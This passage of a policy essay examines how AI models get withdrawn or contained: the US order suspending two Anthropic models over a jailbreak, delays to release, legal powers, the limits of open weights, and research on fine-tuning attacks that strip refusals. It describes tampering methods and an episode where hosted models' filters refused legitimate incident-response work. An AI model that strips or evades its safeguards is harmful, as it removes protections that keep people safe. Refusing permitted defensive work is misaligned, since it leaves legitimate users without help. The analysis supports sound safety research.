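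American customers could legally have kept access to both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. It therefore suspended access for everyone and left its other models running. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (Willison, 2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a short greeting about once a minute. The model replied just before 9:58 p.m., and the next request, at 9:59, failed with an error message that recommended Opus 4.8.

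That was 4 hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. One user's log can't show when the last customer lost access, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how much of that time the company spent reading the order and deciding what to do. A month later, OpenAI took ten days to shut down its research models, though that was a different task. Customers request a hosted model by name, so a host can end their access by refusing requests for that name, without finding every server that holds the weights.

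### What the government feared

Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* draws on a copy of the letter, in which Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. He apparently did not explain the technical evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no specific details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak to the company only verbally.

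The two sides also disagree about what happened before the letter. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes unnamed people on both sides. *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026), from the partisan outlet RedState, repeats an official's remarks to Axios.

| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
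|---|---|---|
| Did the government object to the release? | It pressed Anthropic to pause the release, and the company declined | It tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release |
| How did the company respond to the jailbreak? | It brushed off the first warnings | It never refused to fix anything, but the first call gave no details, only a request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes |
| Could officials reach its leaders? | The company said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |

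Outsiders can't settle these points, but there is better evidence about the jailbreak. Fox Business reports that it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. Anthropic reviewed Amazon's report and found that the technique had led Fable 5 to identify some software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models Anthropic tested could write the exploit, including its small Haiku 4.5.

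Anthropic stood to benefit from this result, but it named the models, so the government and Amazon could repeat the test. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position. On balance, Anthropic's account of this jailbreak is more convincing, though it doesn't settle whether someone could have found a worse one.

If Anthropic is right, the suspension prevented little harm, even though it applied to every user. Anyone looking for those vulnerabilities could have switched to another model, including Opus 4.8, which the error message recommended. Coverage in the earlier formula includes only the copies of one model. When several models can do the same damage, attackers may switch to the others if one is withdrawn.

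### The return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension. Customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait longer. Anthropic promised to restore their access as quickly as possible but gave no date.

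In the meantime Anthropic had trained the classifier described earlier, which blocks nearly all uses of the reported technique. Officials may have lifted the controls because of this new safeguard, so their decision doesn't show that the government accepted Anthropic's view of the original risk.

A host could respond more narrowly to a similar order if it knew its users' nationalities. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check nationality. But a host would have to collect identity documents from a huge number of people to prepare for an order that might never come. It would also have to rely on businesses that build on its API to check their own users.

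### Why a host may keep a faulty model running

Anthropic obeyed the order, which threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", but objected to it the same evening. It argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would essentially stop every leading developer from releasing new models. The case shows that a host can withdraw a popular model within hours of an order, but it is little evidence of when a host would choose to do so.

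A developer can lose a great deal of money by withdrawing a model. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $184 million a day, and an operating loss of $567 million, roughly three days' revenue. It had also committed about $895 billion in spending, nearly all of it on computing. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* notes that most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Shutting down a model therefore cuts income much faster than costs. The loss from withdrawing a single model would be smaller than these company-wide figures suggest, especially if customers moved to another Claude model.

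An invented example shows how this can distort a decision. Suppose a suspected fault would do $1 billion of damage a day if it were real. A shutdown would cost the host $50 million a day and its customers another $50 million. If everyone's losses are counted, the host should shut the model down when the chance that the fault is real exceeds 10% ($100 million divided by $1 billion).

But suppose the host expects to bear only a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business. If it considers only its own losses, it won't switch the model off until the chance reaches 25% ($50 million divided by $200 million). Between 10% and 25%, it keeps running a model it ought to switch off. If the law made it pay for half the damage, its threshold would fall to 10%. Officials can have the opposite bias. An official who would be blamed for an attack, but who loses nothing from a shutdown, may order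 one when the chance is only 1%.

Competition makes a developer even less willing to withdraw a model. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The pledge concerned development, but the same reasoning applies to withdrawal. If a careful company stops and its rivals carry on, customers may move to a less careful supplier, which may leave the world no safer.

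That argument has some force, but it gives a company an excuse most of the time. Amodei has written that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer will seldom have a lead it considers large enough to give up. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concluded from Anthropic's prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A month later, Anthropic announced a delay of its own.

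### Holding models back before release

OpenAI and Anthropic both held models back in the autumn of 2026. In September, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Tom Duff Gordon, one of the company's policy heads, told British MPs that the model did not refuse enough requests and had not made enough progress in alignment (LBC, *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*). He offered the decision as evidence that OpenAI takes safety seriously.

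*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that AI companies need to "slow down enough" to proceed safely, though it opposes a complete halt. On 30 November Amodei announced two delays at Anthropic. The company postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It wanted the time to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, it also put off the general release of some finished models until it could better detect and prevent misuse.

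Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if progress by January was too slow. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. Scripps News adds that he described the company's delays in launching models as costly.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical post on the blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough for it to resume. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month as a risk to investors in its prospectus of 26 October. Meanwhile it kept releasing products, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

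The blogger nonetheless believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That seems right, and the delay also shows somewhat more willingness to act alone than the February policy implied. Independent evaluators working inside the company could check the dates and the reasons. Anthropic has begun to let some in, but thezvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the leading developers have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

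Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, and were up 15.9% by the close, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise is poor evidence that investors reward caution because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the stock that day when it joined a set of global share indexes.

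| Model | Who could use it when the developer acted | Who made the decision | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | The public, for three days | US government ordered limits, Anthropic suspended it for all | 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Selected partners, for three days | As for Fable 5 | 14 days for the first organisations to regain it |
| Mythos, before the June release | At most a limited group | Anthropic | About four months, February to June |
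| GPT-6.1 Astra | No outside customers | OpenAI | Release cancelled |
| Anthropic's next model | Nobody, since pretraining had not begun | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

In this table, developers acted voluntarily only on models that the public did not yet have. Holding back a model is easier than withdrawing one because no customer has built a product on it or signed a contract for it, and no users have grown attached to it, as some did to GPT-4o. The developer still loses expected revenue and perhaps part of its lead. Amodei said that Anthropic probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back Mythos. But a developer that holds back a model still earns money from its existing products, and most customers never learn what the withheld model could do.

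Developers sometimes intervene in a live system without being ordered to. xAI switched off Grok's replies on X within a day of the faulty update, and OpenAI removed the flattering version of GPT-4o. In both cases, though, the fault was publicly embarrassing and the company could expect to restore service quickly. Neither had to leave customers without a comparable model for weeks.

O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to set thresholds for action in advance. A developer could publish its thresholds to show that it would withdraw a model. It would then make the hardest part of the decision when it isn't losing $184 million a day.

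### Who may order a withdrawal

| Who | Legal basis | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Ownership of the weights, control of the servers, and its contracts | Its own commercial interest |
| US Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Unclear whether use of a hosted model counts as an export |
| European Commission | Article 93 of the EU's AI Act | It needs to learn about the risk and gather evidence |

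According to HEAL Security, a security news site, Lutnick relied on a section of the US act that lets the Commerce Department impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule that lets the department require licences where there is an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power over emerging technologies.

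Other experts doubted that the export rules applied, because Anthropic's weights stayed where they were and foreign customers only sent requests to them. Reuters reports that the rules do not control this kind of remote access. Reddie explains the opposing theory, under which letting a foreigner use the model is like giving that person controlled technical knowledge. US law treats such a transfer as a "deemed export" even if both sides are in the United States. Anthropic complied without waiting for a court to decide between these views.

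Export law was also poorly suited to the problem. The order restricted only foreigners, although a jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals. It became a general safety measure by accident, because Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones.

The European Commission has a more direct power. Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 has allowed it to request that the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, restrict, withdraw or recall the model where necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. If the provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power took effect too late to be used in the June dispute, but it would allow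 the Commission to address a safety problem without treating it as an export problem.

To use this power, the Commission needs to know what has gone wrong. Article 55 of the same act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that uncertainty over what counts as a serious incident could lead to underreporting. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a public library of code. It also has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about the breach of the Australian health portal. Late reporting delays a regulator's response, however strong its legal powers are.

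Amodei wants the United States to have a law of this kind. Days before the June order, he proposed that a government agency be able to block or pull models that pose unacceptable risks. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he cited the Federal Aviation Administration as an example and argued that AI models, like aircraft, should pass technical inspections before release. When the government then forced his company, Anthropic, to pull two models, the company repeated that officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". In his November essay, Amodei again called for a power to stop training or deployment. These positions are consistent, though a developer can always claim that a decision against it was not grounded in technical facts.

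### The danger of a single switch

The ability to withdraw a model protects people from its faults, but it also gives whoever can order the withdrawal power over everyone who depends on the model. The June order came from an administration that had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist in a dispute over military uses of its models. That history does not prove the order was retaliation, since officials had a specific jailbreak in mind and lifted the controls within three weeks. But they included no technical evidence in the letter, so customers and the public could not tell whether the order was a security measure or political punishment.

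A government can do far more damage to a company by ordering it to interrupt its products than by refusing to buy from it. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026) reports that government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, whereas the June order interrupted two products for every customer. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned investors in October that similar orders could follow.

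Amazon, which reported the jailbreak, sells access to Claude but also develops competing models. There is no sign that it made the report in bad faith, and it later helped Anthropic review the evidence. Still, a report from one competitor contributed to a worldwide shutdown within days. An official who receives such a report should have someone independent repeat the test, and should check whether other models can do the same thing.

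Customers also face a single point of failure. If a hospital uses one hosted model to sort urgent messages from patients, a government order, a mistake by the host's staff or an attacker with access to the controls could stop the service at once. In June, most customers could fall back on Opus 4.8. If the order had applied to the company instead of two models, a backup from the same supplier would have been useless.

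Even a second American supplier may not protect customers abroad, since one order could cover both suppliers. *The Fable Fiasco*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the action showed foreign governments that the United States is willing and able to cut off American models at any time, for reasons it need not disclose beforehand. A foreign hospital has no vote in the country that controls its supplier and little chance of influencing the decision.

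Defenders of central hosting can reply that spreading copies around the world removes the power to withdraw a model but leaves the danger that power was meant to control. If a model turns out to help people make a biological weapon, the same copies that free a hospital from depending on its supplier would let terrorists keep using the model. Defenders can add that the law can limit how officials use the power. It could require them to publish their criteria, show their evidence to an independent technical body, try a narrower restriction first, and renew the order periodically to keep it in force. In an emergency, officials could act immediately and face this review within days.

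This is a good reply to the fear of political abuse, at least in a country whose courts can enforce the rules. It helps the foreign hospital much less. The hospital needs a backup outside the supplier's jurisdiction, perhaps a less capable model on its own servers, and should practise switching to it. The supplier can then withdraw a dangerous model without stopping urgent care, which makes the decision to withdraw it easier.

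It is not clear how many customers drew this conclusion in June. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% from the second quarter to the third, so there was no mass departure. When thezvi discusses why growth slowed in the third quarter, he mentions the quality of rival models, Fable's data retention rules and possible seasonal effects, but not the suspension. But this is weak evidence that few customers drew the conclusion, because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, every other Claude model stayed available, and a large organisation may need a year to change suppliers. Revenue figures would also not show whether a customer that kept paying for Claude had installed an open-weight model as a backup.

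## When the weights are public

Anthropic could suspend Fable 5 within hours because users reached the model only through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners ran. If Anthropic had published the weights, it could have taken down its own download page, but anyone with a copy could have kept using the model. Publishing the weights removes reach, the one condition that central hosting guarantees, and changes the other four.

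| Condition | What changes when the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Someone notices the fault | The developer has no logs and depends on public reports, though outsiders can study the model directly |
| Someone decides to act | Each owner of a copy decides what to do with that copy |
| The action reaches every copy | It reaches only the copies whose owners cooperate |
| The action works | Users can switch off filters and train away refusals |
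| People can repair the harm | The developer usually doesn't know whom to warn |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face. OpenAI can't roll those copies back as it did with GPT-4o.

A developer can publish a corrected version of an open model, but users may ignore it, sometimes for good reasons. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists as one benefit of open weights that providers can't change or retire a model once people are using it. The campaigners who wanted to keep GPT-4o would have welcomed that. But users who stay on an old version are left with its faults, and someone who is misusing a model has no reason to install a safer one.

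### The attempt to recall WizardLM-2

In April 2024 Microsoft tried to take back WizardLM-2, a family of three language models that one of its research teams had released. OctoAI, which rented out access to open models, dates the release to a Monday, which would be 15 April. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* says Tuesday, and time zones may explain the difference.

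Within hours Microsoft deleted the model from GitHub and Hugging Face. Its rules require a Deployment Safety Board to approve every model before publication, and the team had skipped a mandatory test of how readily the model produces toxic text. In an apology on 16 April, reproduced by Android Authority, the team said it had not released a model for months and was unfamiliar with the new process.

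404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test* reports that by then several people had downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to the same two sites. OctoAI also kept serving the largest version to its customers, under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". The response came within hours, which would have been excellent for a hosted model, but it was too late here because a single surviving copy is enough to make more.

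OctoAI then had another company, Vijil, test the model for toxicity. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100, better than the open model it was built on, which scored 89.46. But only 50 of the 9,900 prompts were adversarial attacks, and WizardLM-2 failed two of those. OctoAI also had a commercial interest in a good result. Still, there is no sign that the model did serious harm. Microsoft was lucky, because the recall would also have failed if the missing test had uncovered something dangerous.

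### What a publisher can still do

Removing a model from the main download sites will put off casual users, who must then find a copy elsewhere and trust that nobody has altered it. But the sites have trouble policing what they hold. *Beyond the binary*, from the European think tank CFG, counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025. According to Casper and colleagues, thousands of open text models are versions retrained specifically to disable safeguards.

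A licence can forbid harmful uses and give the developer grounds to sue, but the developer has to learn of a violation before it can act. The licence may deter a company with a reputation and assets to protect, but not a criminal group.

The largest open models need expensive servers, so many people rent access from a hosting company instead of running their own copy. The host can screen requests, ban accounts and stop serving the model, much as the developer of a closed model can. If all the large hosts dropped a dangerous model together, they would cut off everyone without suitable hardware. But hosts have no obligation to do this, and a customer turned away by one can go to another.

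The developer has the most control before publication. It can begin with hosted access or a small group of testers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. OpenAI took a similar approach in its staged release of GPT-2. Casper and colleagues also describe split deployment, in which the user's machine runs part of the model and the developer's server runs the rest. This keeps the developer in control, but the model runs more slowly because the two machines must communicate for every piece of text it produces. An attacker may be able to reconstruct the developer's part if it is small.

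Before releasing the weights, the developer can retrain its own model to be as harmful as possible, to find out what others could do with it. As far as Casper and colleagues know, gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer reported such a test before release.

CFG proposes staged release as a general rule, with developers opening a model only as far as they can show is safe. But developers judge safety differently, and one developer's caution does little if a competitor publishes an equally dangerous model. In 2025 Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and kept it behind an API with extra protections. CFG points out that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, published an update to its open model R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure weapons knowledge, so R1 may have been less dangerous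 than Opus 4.

### Safeguards built into the weights

Because users can remove separate filters, researchers have tried to build protection into the weights. The main threat to this protection is fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of chosen examples. Each step adjusts the weights slightly, and a few harmful examples can be enough to stop a model from refusing harmful requests.

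Early defences tried to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Henderson and colleagues proposed the idea in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), and a later method called TAR simulates attacks during training so that the finished model will resist them. Developers of such defences often report that they withstand thousands of fine-tuning steps or examples, but according to Casper and colleagues, even the best last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them.

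One reason for the discrepancy is that a defence may hold against one version of an attack but fail against another that uses a different learning rate or data. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore searched for the most damaging version of each attack. They tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, usually trying 40 settings for each combination. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or useless answer) to 1 (a specific and convincing one). An attack counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, since a model that has lost those abilities is of little use to an attacker.

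Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR lowered the worst score for Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 0.88 to 0.76, but it also cut the model's result on the general test from about 0.45 to 0.18, even before any attack. Harmless fine-tuning also weakened the safeguards, so a company may damage them by accident when it adapts an open model to its own documents. Most of the models had at most 8 billion weights, but the two larger ones tested were about as easy to tamper with.

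A more promising approach keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. A program flagged documents containing two or more suspicious terms. In the stricter version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the main training text. In the other, a classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored those it judged harmless. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training and caused no visible loss of unrelated abilities.

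The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology. The models still substantially resisted this after 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text), more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. The table compares this attack with others.

| Defence | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, a training method tuned against this attack, on Qwen3-8B | At most 64 steps, with 2% harmful data | Harm score of 0.07, against 0.56 without the defence |
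| The same method | Full-strength fine-tuning | Harm score of at least 0.82 |
| TAR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Worst of nine attacks | Harm score of 0.76, against 0.88 without the defence |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens | Substantial resistance |
| Filtered data plus circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics | Fine-tuning, with the relevant text supplied in the prompt | Defence fails |

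The *Deep Ignorance* result is impressive, but the attack used to test it was cheap. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour each. An attacker would have to spend more than this to succeed, but nobody knows how much more. Collecting suitable biology texts might be harder than paying for the computing.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information it is given. When the prompt included a scientific abstract containing the answer, the filtered models did well on the biology questions. An agent that can search the web could find such material itself, though this may help an attacker less than it seems, since a person could find it with the same search tool.

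Filtering training data works better for removing a narrow body of knowledge than for preventing other faults. Casper and colleagues report that it has not produced lasting protection against tendencies such as toxicity. It is also unclear whether filtering can remove the ability to attack computers while keeping the ability to defend them, because both draw on the same skills. A developer couldn't use it to ensure that an open model never flatters users or ignores an instruction to stop.

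### Copies that leave without permission

A developer that never publishes its weights can still lose control of them. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but people kept sharing them. Vetting applicants did not prevent the leak, because any one recipient could pass on the file.

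Theft may be harder to notice than a public leak. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research institute RAND, identifies 38 ways to attack a developer's weights, from bribing staff to breaking into servers. A spy agency that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret. The developer would still believe it could withdraw every copy, and its logs would contain no record of what the thief did with the model. Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining until it had better protection against theft therefore directly affects whether it can withdraw the model later.

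An outsider can also copy much of what a model does without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a hosted model many prompts and trains another model on the answers. Stanford researchers reported in March 2023 that they had built a chatbot called Alpaca this way for less than $600 in total, by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples collected from an OpenAI model. Alpaca was much weaker than today's models, but it followed instructions well enough to attract wide interest.

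In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using Claude's answers to train their own models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Because Anthropic hosts Claude centrally, it could find the pattern and ban the accounts, but it could not retrieve the answers. A model trained on them may acquire some of Claude's skills without its safeguards, and if its developer publishes the weights, nobody can withdraw it.

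### How long hosting contains a capability

Even if nobody copies a hosted model, other developers eventually build open models that can do the same things. Withdrawing a model because it is too good at hacking therefore contains that ability only until an open model catches up. This limit does not apply to behavioural faults that competitors are not trying to reproduce, such as the flattery of users in the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI removed.

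The lag used to be longer. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* estimates that an open model took more than a year to match GPT-4. But DeepSeek released the first strong open reasoning model only four months after OpenAI's o1-preview. The research group Epoch AI has since tracked the lag with an index that combines many benchmarks, and its page *Open-weight models* also collects results for particular skills.

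| Measure | Published | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI, hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI, reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

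AISI got the shorter figure from 70 separate hacking tasks and the longer one from simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a multi-step attack. GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the separate tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI has less confidence in the second comparison because it used fewer tests, and the networks had no defenders.

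These lags are a poor guide to what happens after a sudden advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI's October result suggests that open models had not yet repeated those jumps. The best open model, GLM-5.3, was available by 21 August, so the closed models it matched probably date from February or earlier.

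An open model can do damage even while it lags behind. Browser makers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used such fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks needed only one click from the user. Criminals could do the same, and no host can withdraw the model, so browser makers need to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

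Restricting hosted models is still useful, although *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) concludes from the shrinking gap that it no longer matters much. That gap is still four to seven months, which gives defenders with early access time to find and repair weaknesses, and refusals matter in the meantime. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes tests by the non-profit SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Users can jailbreak closed models too, but this takes effort, and a host can patch the jailbreaks.

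A delay before a dangerous ability spreads helps only those who fix their systems in time. A large software company may repair a flaw within days, while a hospital with old equipment may need a year. If the ability spreads after six months, the hospital will still be vulnerable, and a shorter delay would leave it vulnerable for longer.

Price also affects how quickly an ability spreads. At the rates AISI used, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude, which may partly make up for V4-Pro being the weaker model.

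Use of open models is harder to measure. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to models from many companies, found that open models handled about a third of its traffic in late 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put their share of business use that year at 11%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly developers who like to compare models, which may explain the difference. Neither figure includes most private copies, and both predate the models of summer 2026. That summer, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judged GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of much of the coding work that had made Anthropic's revenue grow, so the share has probably risen. Download counts don't show how much a model is used, since one company may download it once and serve it to a million people.

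### The case for publishing weights

Open weights let outsiders check a model for themselves. A researcher with only API access sees just the model's answers, and the host can change the model between experiments. With the weights, researchers can examine the model's internal computations and repeat each other's work. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. *TamperBench*, which provides some of the best evidence about the dangers of open weights, also depended on developers publishing them.

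Anyone can also repair an open model or build protection for it. In August 2026 the French developer Mistral released Shieldstral, a small open classifier that screens text and images according to rules written in ordinary language. A hospital could add it to an open model without waiting for that model's developer. Such fixes protect only those who install them, so they work better against accidents than against deliberate misuse.

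A copy on one's own server also keeps working when a supplier withdraws its model or refuses a request. Hugging Face needed this in July 2026, when its staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, full of real attack commands, to reconstruct the attack by OpenAI's agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model there also kept the stolen credentials in the log from reaching another company.

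Other sources support much of this account. Fortune (2026) reports that the hosted models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. Nobody outside Hugging Face has checked how much time GLM-5.2 saved, and the company benefits from the story because its business is distributing open models.

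The case shows that filters on hosted models can obstruct legitimate defenders in an emergency, but not that every powerful model should be open. A host could approve security teams in advance and loosen its filters for them, though a small organisation under attack might not have applied in time. Hugging Face says the incident is no argument against safeguards on hosted models, and advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own servers. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a hospital can't change its methods in a week as a ransomware gang can.

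Defenders of open weights, including Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), also argue that only added risk should count. If a criminal can already get the same help from a search engine or another model, publishing one more model adds little risk, and a ban would give up the benefits while preventing almost no harm. The argument is sound, and it has exposed weak claims about danger, made without comparing a model with what was already available.

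There is good evidence that public weights add risk in at least one area. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. CFG acknowledges that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, such as their use in attacks that could kill large numbers of people. That is reassuring about the models released so far, but less so about much more capable ones.

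The comparison can also mislead when developers make it one release at a time. If ten open models each raise a risk by 5% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully say its model added little, but together the models raise the risk by 63%. A fairer test would compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its latest competitor.

The risk added by publishing a model can also change after publication. Suppose an open model and a hosted one can both help attack hospital software, and the hosted one has a known jailbreak. Publishing the open model seems to add little risk. A month later the host patches the jailbreak, and the open model becomes the easier one for an attacker to use. If the hospitals then repair the software, the added risk from both models falls. A developer can therefore reduce the risk by hosting a model until defenders have fixed the weaknesses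 it can exploit, then publishing it.

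## Models on customers' servers and on devices

A developer can keep a model's weights secret without running the model on its own servers. Google, for example, sells versions of Gemini that run in customers' data centres, including some with no internet connection. Other closed models run on phones, in cars and in robots. The customer then holds a copy of the weights, usually locked inside other software, and the developer may be unable to monitor or stop that copy. The table shows typical arrangements, though contracts vary.

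| Where the model runs | Who can see its use | Who can update it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated government network | The agency and its contractors | The agency, with a replacement from the developer | The agency |
| Company data centre | The company, and the developer if the company shares its logs | The company, with versions the developer supplies | The company, or the developer through an expiring licence |
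| Phone | The owner | The phone's maker or Google, once the phone installs the update | The owner, or the maker through an update |
| Car | The driver, and the manufacturer if the car sends data back | The manufacturer, often with the owner's consent | The driver, or the manufacturer through an update |
| Robot | The operator | The operator or the robot's maker | Anyone who can reach the emergency stop |

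### The Pentagon's fear of a remote switch

In 2026 two American courts considered whether a developer could interfere with a customer's copy of a model. The Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. Anthropic's terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

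On 27 February 2026 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Days later Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, formally designated the company a supply chain risk, which excluded it from defence work. In the supporting memo, Emil Michael, the official negotiating Anthropic's contract, warned that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour during military operations.

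Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in both California and Washington. In March and April it told the courts that it could not see how the Pentagon used a deployed model, change the model or switch it off remotely. Axios' *Anthropic* reports that the company also pointed out that the Pentagon can test models before deploying them.

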